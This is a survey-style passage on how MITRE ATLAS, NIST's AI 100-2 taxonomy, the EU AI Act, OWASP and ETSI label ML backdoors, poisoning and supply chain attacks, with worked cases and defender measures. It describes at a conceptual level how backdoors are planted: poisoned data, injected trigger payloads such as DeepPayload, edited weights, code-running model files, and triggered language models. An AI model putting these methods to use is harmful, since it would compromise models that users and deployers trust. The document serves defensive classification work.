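"Pre-trained ML Model with Backdoor" had become "ML Supply Chain Compromise". The description was almost the same, so the new title corrected the old mismatch. It also had four subdivisions, for hardware, software, data and models. The backdoor itself, with its trigger, had moved to a technique called "Backdoor ML Model". The attacker could plant it in two ways:

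- "Poison ML Model" meant training the model on poisoned data or interfering with its training.
- "Inject Payload" meant adding something to the model file that detects the trigger, bypasses the model and produces the attacker's answer.

The 2020 matrix used "Model Poisoning" as the heading for its description of a backdoor, but by March 2022 the heading was "Backdoor ML Model" and poisoning was one way to carry it out. Hong and colleagues had reached much the same view in 2021 through their work on attacks that edit a model's weights by hand. Their attack fits the new scheme poorly, though, because it involves no training and adds no separate payload to the file.

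Data poisoning remained a separate technique, "Poison Training Data", and its description still included a weakness that a trigger activates. MITRE noted that the attacker may or may not need to change the labels, so the technique can include clean-label attacks.

Suppose an attacker downloads a public traffic sign classifier, trains a backdoor into it, uploads the altered copy and waits for a carmaker to use it. The table matches each step of this attack to the March 2022 entries.

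| Step | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker downloads the classifier | Acquire Public ML Artifacts | Resource development |
| The attacker makes mislabelled pictures of signs with a sticker | Poison Training Data | Resource development; persistence |
| The attacker trains the classifier on them | Backdoor ML Model: Poison ML Model | Persistence; ML attack staging |
| The carmaker downloads the altered copy | ML Supply Chain Compromise: Model | Initial access |
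| The attacker puts a sticker on a real sign | Craft Adversarial Data: Insert Backdoor Trigger | ML attack staging |
| The car misreads the sign | Evade ML Model | Defence evasion; impact |

This division helps a defender more than a single entry would, because each step is a chance to stop the attack and different people control different steps. The carmaker's purchasing staff can refuse a model from an unknown source, and its engineers can look for odd inputs once the car is on the road. The division also lets MITRE avoid deciding whether a backdoor is a kind of poisoning, because an attack can use both techniques.

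No single entry describes the whole attack, so someone counting incidents would have to decide which of the six rows to count. The entries in the last two rows also apply to attacks on untampered models, since "Craft Adversarial Data" includes ordinary adversarial examples and "Evade ML Model" covers any input that stops a model from identifying something correctly. Readers of a report that recorded only those two steps could not tell whether anyone had planted a backdoor.

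The scheme is less suited to a dishonest trainer. The entry on compromised models describes open-source models that the victim downloads and adapts, and the only other technique for initial access in March 2022 was the use of stolen or abused accounts. Neither describes a company that is paid to train a model and so doesn't need to break in. Entry 10 of Microsoft's 2019 list, which covers a malicious outside trainer, therefore has no exact counterpart, although the trainer's work fits "Poison ML Model". The 2020 matrix had come closer, with an entry from ATT&CK on abusing trusted contractors.

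In October 2021, MITRE (2021) added a case study of DeepPayload, a backdoor attack on mobile apps in which researchers inserted a trigger detector and a conditional branch into finished models. The attacker needs no prior knowledge of the original model. The researchers tested the attack on five models with real-world samples from 30 users, and the trigger worked 93.5% of the time. The backdoor reduced accuracy by no more than 1.4% and added less than 2 milliseconds to the models' response time.

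The researchers then examined apps from Google Play and found 54 that were vulnerable. These included apps for recognising banknotes, parental control, face authentication and financial services, according to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities. The study shows that an attacker could have altered the models in those apps, but not that anyone had.

DeepPayload is a clear example of "Inject Payload", and a backdoor that does not depend on poisoning the developer's data. Yet two years after MITRE gave backdoors their own technique, AVID still filed the case under poisoning of incoming data and adversarial examples (evasion), as well as model compromise.

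### The entries in order of date

| Date | Document | Entry | Heading | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019, after an initial version in 2018 | *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, by Siva Kumar and colleagues | "Attacking the ML supply chain" and "Backdoor ML" | Intentional failures, separate from poisoning | Gu and colleagues' audit and sign classifier |
| November 2019 | Threat modelling guide, by Marshall and colleagues | The same two attacks, both rated critical | Threats specific to machine learning, separate from data poisoning | Mainly the list by Siva Kumar and colleagues |
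| November 2019, current copy | Bug bar, by Marshall and colleagues | "Attack ML Supply Chain" and "Backdoored Algorithm from Malicious ML Provider" | Separate from data poisoning; the backdoor row describes a leak of training data | The same list |
| October 2020 | Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, from MITRE and Microsoft | "Pre-trained ML Model with Backdoor" | Initial access | None cited in the entry |
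| October 2020 | The same matrix | "Model Poisoning", which describes the trigger | Defence evasion | None cited in the entry |
| May to June 2021 | ATLAS, from MITRE and partners | Entries for supply chain compromise, tampering with models and poisoned data | Techniques under several tactics | Successor to the 2020 matrix |
| October 2021 | ATLAS case study, from MITRE | "Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning Models in Mobile Apps" | Case studies | The DeepPayload research |
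| March 2022 | ATLAS website, from MITRE | "Backdoor ML Model", with poisoning as one of two methods | Persistence; ML attack staging | None cited in the entry |

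## Where do current frameworks put backdoors?

MITRE avoided deciding whether a backdoor is a kind of poisoning, but NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST AI 100-2, has treated backdoors as a form of poisoning since a public draft in March 2023. The taxonomy has the same main title as the Berkeley group's 2011 paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, but different people wrote it.

### Three editions of the NIST taxonomy

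Oprea and Vassilev (2023) wrote the draft to create standard terms that would unify earlier classifications. NIST published it on 8 March 2023 and took comments until 30 September. Oprea and Vassilev sort attacks by when they happen, what the attacker wants to damage (availability, integrity or privacy), and what the attacker controls and knows. They count any attack during training as poisoning, whether the attacker controls data, labels, parameters or code. They divide poisoning into four classes. Availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning correspond to the three kinds that Cinà and colleagues had described, although NIST uses "availability" for indiscriminate poisoning. In the fourth class, model poisoning, the attacker controls the model and its parameters.

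The classes overlap because the first three names describe an effect and "model poisoning" describes a method. An attack that edits a model's weights to plant a backdoor belongs in two classes. Oprea and Vassilev note that model poisoning can result in either a targeted attack or a backdoor.

Both later editions keep the four classes, and because the classes overlap, two of the best-known early attacks fall into different ones. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) put BadNets under backdoor poisoning and the Purdue group's attack on finished models under model poisoning, although either attack can leave the user with a downloaded network that has a hidden trigger. They describe BadNets only as adding a patch to some training images and changing the labels, and leave out the dishonest trainer whom Gu and colleagues had in mind.

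The January 2024 edition divides the taxonomy into predictive AI, such as image classifiers, and generative AI, such as chatbots. It adds a section on supply chain attacks to the generative part. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) revised that section and gave each attack an identification number.

| | March 2023 draft | January 2024 edition | March 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | A class of poisoning | A class of poisoning | A class of poisoning, with separate numbers for ordinary and clean-label backdoors |
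| Supply chain attacks | No section; a mention under model poisoning | A section in the generative part | A section in the generative part, and an index entry for both kinds of AI |
| Model files that run code | No section | A section, "Deserialization Vulnerability" | No section |

Vassilev and colleagues put their supply chain section under generative AI. They point out that with generative AI, different organisations more often collect the data, train the model and build the product. The placement is still odd, since Gu and colleagues first described the problem for image classifiers. The predictive AI part refers readers to the generative section for more on supply chains, so a carmaker buying a road sign classifier has to look there for the advice.

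The 2025 index also differs from the text on supply chain attacks. The section on supply chains covers both poisoned data and poisoned models, but the index lists only model poisoning under that heading. Poisoning a public dataset with triggered examples is therefore a supply chain attack according to the text but not according to the index. Model poisoning has three numbers in the index, one each for availability, integrity and the supply chain.

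Frameworks do not always classify attacks that use triggers as backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that makes language models summarise text wrongly whenever a query contains a certain word or phrase. They present it as targeted poisoning, although they call the word or phrase a trigger and it works like any other backdoor trigger.

### Does the 2025 definition need poisoned data?

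The glossary in the 2025 edition defines a backdoor poisoning attack as "a poisoning attack that causes a model to perform an adversary-selected behaviour" when inputs "follow a particular backdoor pattern". The entry *backdoor poisoning attack* in NIST's online glossary has the same wording. The 2024 definition referred to changed predictions, whereas "behaviour" also covers a language model that writes insecure code when triggered.

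The definition does not mention training data, so its reach depends on what counts as a poisoning attack. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as interference with a model during its training stage, either by inserting malicious data or by "modifying the training process itself". Backdoors made without a poisoned dataset fare differently under this definition:

- **Altered training code** counts, because it changes the training process. The class is less clear. The entry for poisoning calls such interference model poisoning, while the entry for model poisoning requires control of the parameters, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attacker never touches directly.
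- **A backdoor in the architecture** counts. Vassilev and colleagues added this attack to their section on backdoor poisoning in 2025 and describe it as a change to the model's structure during training.
- **Weights edited by hand** fall outside the glossary definition if training has already finished. But the main text describes model poisoning as an attempt to modify the trained model directly, which includes them.
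- **A backdoor added by a compiler or by flipping bits in memory** does not count, because the attacker acts after training. It does not fit the deployment-time classes well either, since evasion changes the input and privacy attacks extract information.

NIST's term "backdoor poisoning" covers more than backdoors made by data poisoning, but it leaves out some backdoors. Its current definition improves on the 2024 glossary, in which the attacker "first poisons the data" and changes the labels. Read literally, the 2024 definition excluded the clean-label backdoors that the same edition described.

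The new wording is circular. Vassilev and colleagues define a backdoor pattern as something that triggers behaviour in a model "subject to a backdoor poisoning attack", and define the attack by its use of a backdoor pattern. Both definitions also identify a backdoor by its origin in an attack, so they exclude backdoors that arise naturally.

NIST's glossary entry for "trojan" is also confusing. In 2024 it defined a trojan as malicious code or logic in a software or hardware system. The 2025 entry defines it as a malicious modification to a model, which is closer to how researchers use the word, but also uses "trojan" interchangeably with "backdoor pattern", NIST's term for the trigger. A report of a trojan could therefore refer to either the modified model or the trigger that activates the backdoor.

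### ATLAS renames the backdoor

In a copy of ATLAS from November 2024, MITRE still used the name "ML Supply Chain Compromise", with the same four subdivisions as in 2022. MITRE had already begun to replace "ML" with "AI" in other names, and in 2025 it did the same for the techniques covering supply chains and tampered models.

| What the attacker does | Name in March 2022 | Name since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
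| Gets in through a compromised supplier or component | ML Supply Chain Compromise | AI Supply Chain Compromise |
| Corrupts the training data | Poison Training Data | Poison Training Data |
| Tampers with the model | Backdoor ML Model | Manipulate AI Model |
| Adds the trigger to an input | Insert Backdoor Trigger | Insert Backdoor Trigger |

The new name for tampering with a model describes the attacker's action and no longer refers to a hidden response. MITRE now divides this technique into poisoning the model, modifying its architecture and embedding malware. Poisoning the model includes editing its weights directly, so the technique now covers Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors, which fitted the 2022 scheme badly. The drawback is that a learned backdoor and a file that runs malicious code share a parent technique, although they need different checks.

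In 2024, MITRE's subdivision for compromised models already included models compromised with ordinary malware and those compromised with machine learning techniques. MITRE explained that loading a model often means running saved code. The subdivision for data was similarly broad, covering poisoned examples, malware in a dataset, and labels that an attacker had changed at an outside labelling service.

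MITRE also described an attacker who buys an expired web address that a dataset links to and replaces the content with poisoned examples. An analyst would record the purchase as acquiring infrastructure and the replacement as publishing a poisoned dataset. Anyone who searched only for "Poison Training Data" could miss both steps.

### The EU, OWASP and ETSI

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. It requires providers to guard, where appropriate, against data poisoning (manipulating the training dataset), model poisoning (manipulating "pre-trained components used in training"), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws". It does not list backdoors separately.

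The definition of model poisoning fits a company that downloads a backdoored network and retrains it, as in Gu and colleagues' experiment with Swedish signs. It fits outsourced training less well, because a finished model that the buyer uses as delivered is not obviously a component "used in training". The attack could count as data poisoning if the contractor trained on triggered images, but probably not if the contractor edited the weights. "Model flaws" might cover the remaining cases, though the phrase is vague enough to cover almost anything.

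The same article also requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's weaknesses. A hired contractor may not count as unauthorised, and Microsoft's 2019 list has the same problem.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, puts backdoors under two entries in the 2025 edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. The first, "Data and Model Poisoning", describes backdoors with triggers and also mentions malicious pickle files. OWASP widened this entry from "Training Data Poisoning" in the 2023 edition. The second, "Supply Chain", covers pretrained models with hidden backdoors.

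ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025. It organises them by what developers and operators must do, not by type of attack. For example, developers have to publish hashes of the model components they release and keep records of where public training data came from. This avoids the argument over names, but a developer could meet both requirements and still release a backdoored model.

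### Three cases, several labels

The table applies these frameworks to three cases. In the contractor case, an outside company trains a road-sign classifier and returns it with a backdoor that a sticker activates. In the dataset case, a company trains its own model on a public dataset that contains triggered examples. In the file case, somebody downloads a model that runs an attacker's program when it loads. OWASP's list is for language models, so its row treats the sign classifier as one.

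| Framework | Contractor's model with a sticker trigger | Public dataset with triggered examples | Downloaded file that runs code |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, March 2023 draft | Backdoor poisoning; also model poisoning if the contractor edited the weights | Backdoor poisoning | No clear place |
| NIST, January 2024 | The same two classes | Backdoor poisoning; also a supply chain attack if the model is generative | Deserialization vulnerability |
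| NIST, March 2025 | The same two classes, with a further number for supply chain model poisoning | Backdoor poisoning; a supply chain attack in the text but not in the index | Outside the taxonomy's scope, although some of its wording fits |
| MITRE ATLAS, names since 2025 | Manipulate AI Model; Insert Backdoor Trigger; loosely, AI Supply Chain Compromise | Poison Training Data; AI Supply Chain Compromise | Manipulate AI Model; AI Supply Chain Compromise |
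| OWASP, 2025 | Data and Model Poisoning; Supply Chain | Data and Model Poisoning; Supply Chain | Data and Model Poisoning; Supply Chain |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Data poisoning if the contractor used triggered images; otherwise perhaps only "model flaws" | Data poisoning | No specific label; the general duty of cybersecurity |
| ETSI, 2025 | No attack label; duties on supply chains and testing | No attack label; a duty to record the data's source | No attack label; duties on supply chains |

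The dataset case is the easiest to place, since every framework that names attacks has a heading for poisoned data. The contractor case is the hardest, because it gets at least two labels from NIST, MITRE and OWASP. Under the AI Act, its label depends on how the contractor planted the backdoor, which the buyer usually cannot find out from the model.

All three cases fit the same two entries in OWASP's list. A team can use the list as a reminder that these attacks exist, but a count of incidents under either entry would include both models that learned a backdoor and files that contain malware.

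In 2024, Vassilev and colleagues listed file formats, including pickle, that can run arbitrary code when loaded. The 2025 edition of their taxonomy has no such section. It covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and leaves the rest to ordinary cybersecurity. That boundary is sensible, but the edition still describes supply chain model poisoning as suppliers adding "malicious code" to models. A reader could easily take this to mean a pickle attack, although the example that follows is a manipulation of the randomness in training.

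### What each label asks of a defender

A defender can examine the training data, verify where a model or dataset came from, inspect the finished model, or control its inputs and outputs. How useful each measure is depends on the case.

| Measure | Contractor's model | Public dataset | Downloaded file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the data | Impossible if the contractor keeps the data; unreliable if the contractor chooses what to show | Can find triggered examples | Irrelevant |
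| Verify the origin | Confirms that the contractor sent the model | Finds changes made after publication | Finds a swapped file, but not a malicious publisher |
| Inspect the model | Can find some triggers | Can find some triggers after training | Requires a scan of the file, not of the learned behaviour |
| Control inputs and outputs | Can limit the damage | Can limit the damage | Too late, because the code runs on loading |

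The label matters because a framework usually attaches advice to it. For backdoor poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues suggest cleaning the training data, reconstructing the trigger, inspecting and repairing the model, and using certified defences. One certified defence splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their answers, so that a few poisoned examples can influence only a few of the models. This can help a company that trains on a public dataset, but not a buyer who receives a finished classifier, because the defence has to be applied during training.

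The same buyer would find even less suitable advice under "model poisoning". Most of the defences there are for collaborative learning, where a server can compare the participants' updates, but a buyer with one contractor has nothing to compare. Vassilev and colleagues say that supply chain attacks remain hard to counter when the attacker controls the training code. They suggest adapting methods for proving that a program is correct, but note that randomness in training makes this difficult. They call designing models that can withstand supply chain poisoning a critical open problem.

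Cleaning a poisoned dataset also has limits. One method groups the training examples by the network's internal activations, since the triggered examples may form their own cluster. According to Vassilev and colleagues, such methods work better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large share of the data. They cite experiments by Severi and colleagues in which two of these methods failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

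If someone discovers the backdoor later, a technique called poison forensics can trace a wrong answer back to the examples that caused it. This gives the company a reason to keep its training data.

When a framework classifies backdoors as a supply chain problem, the usual advice is to check hashes. If a dataset is a list of web addresses, the publisher can supply a hash of each item so that users can detect changed content. The 2024 edition warns that this may not scale to some of the largest datasets. Checking hashes also doesn't detect examples that were already poisoned when the publisher computed the hashes.

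The 2024 edition recommended guarding against malicious files with regular scans and safer formats such as safetensors, which stores a model's numbers without executable code. The 2025 edition still mentions scans in its supply chain advice, but no longer mentions safer formats, the simpler precaution.

Vassilev and colleagues also mention detecting triggers as inputs arrive, and they advise treating a model as an untrusted part of a larger system so that a bad output does less harm. A carmaker cannot keep stickers off road signs, but its cars could compare the classifier's answer with a map of speed limits and slow down if the two disagree. This check works the same way whether the backdoor came from data, weights or a compiler, and it does not require finding the trigger first.

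### Does the label change what defenders do?

There seems to be no direct evidence that the way a backdoor is classified affects which checks security teams carry out, and nobody appears to have tested it. Researchers could do so fairly simply by giving teams the same backdoored model, describing it to some as data poisoning and to others as a supply chain compromise, and recording which checks each team carries out. Plausibly, a team that heard "data poisoning" might ask for the training set, while the others might start with the supplier.

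The existing evidence concerns frameworks or guidance in general. Microsoft reported that its 2019 list changed how it develops software, but this is the company's own account and does not isolate the effect of listing backdoors separately. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that new government guidance had no visible effect on how often people signed software packages or models. Their study did not test labels, but it gives some reason to doubt that publishing a better classification is enough to change habits.

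NIST's taxonomy is voluntary. The AI Act could have more influence, because a provider of a high-risk system may have to show which attacks it considered. But a provider could satisfy the wording on data poisoning by vetting its dataset, without checking the finished model for a backdoor.

Real incidents so far offer little evidence on whether a separate label for backdoors would help anyone respond to an attack. Vassilev and colleagues list three cases of poisoning outside research: the corruption of Microsoft's Tay chatbot, mass emails meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and altered ransomware samples submitted to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. In each case, attackers fed bad examples to a system that kept learning after its release. Vassilev and colleagues do not report a secret trigger in any of the three.
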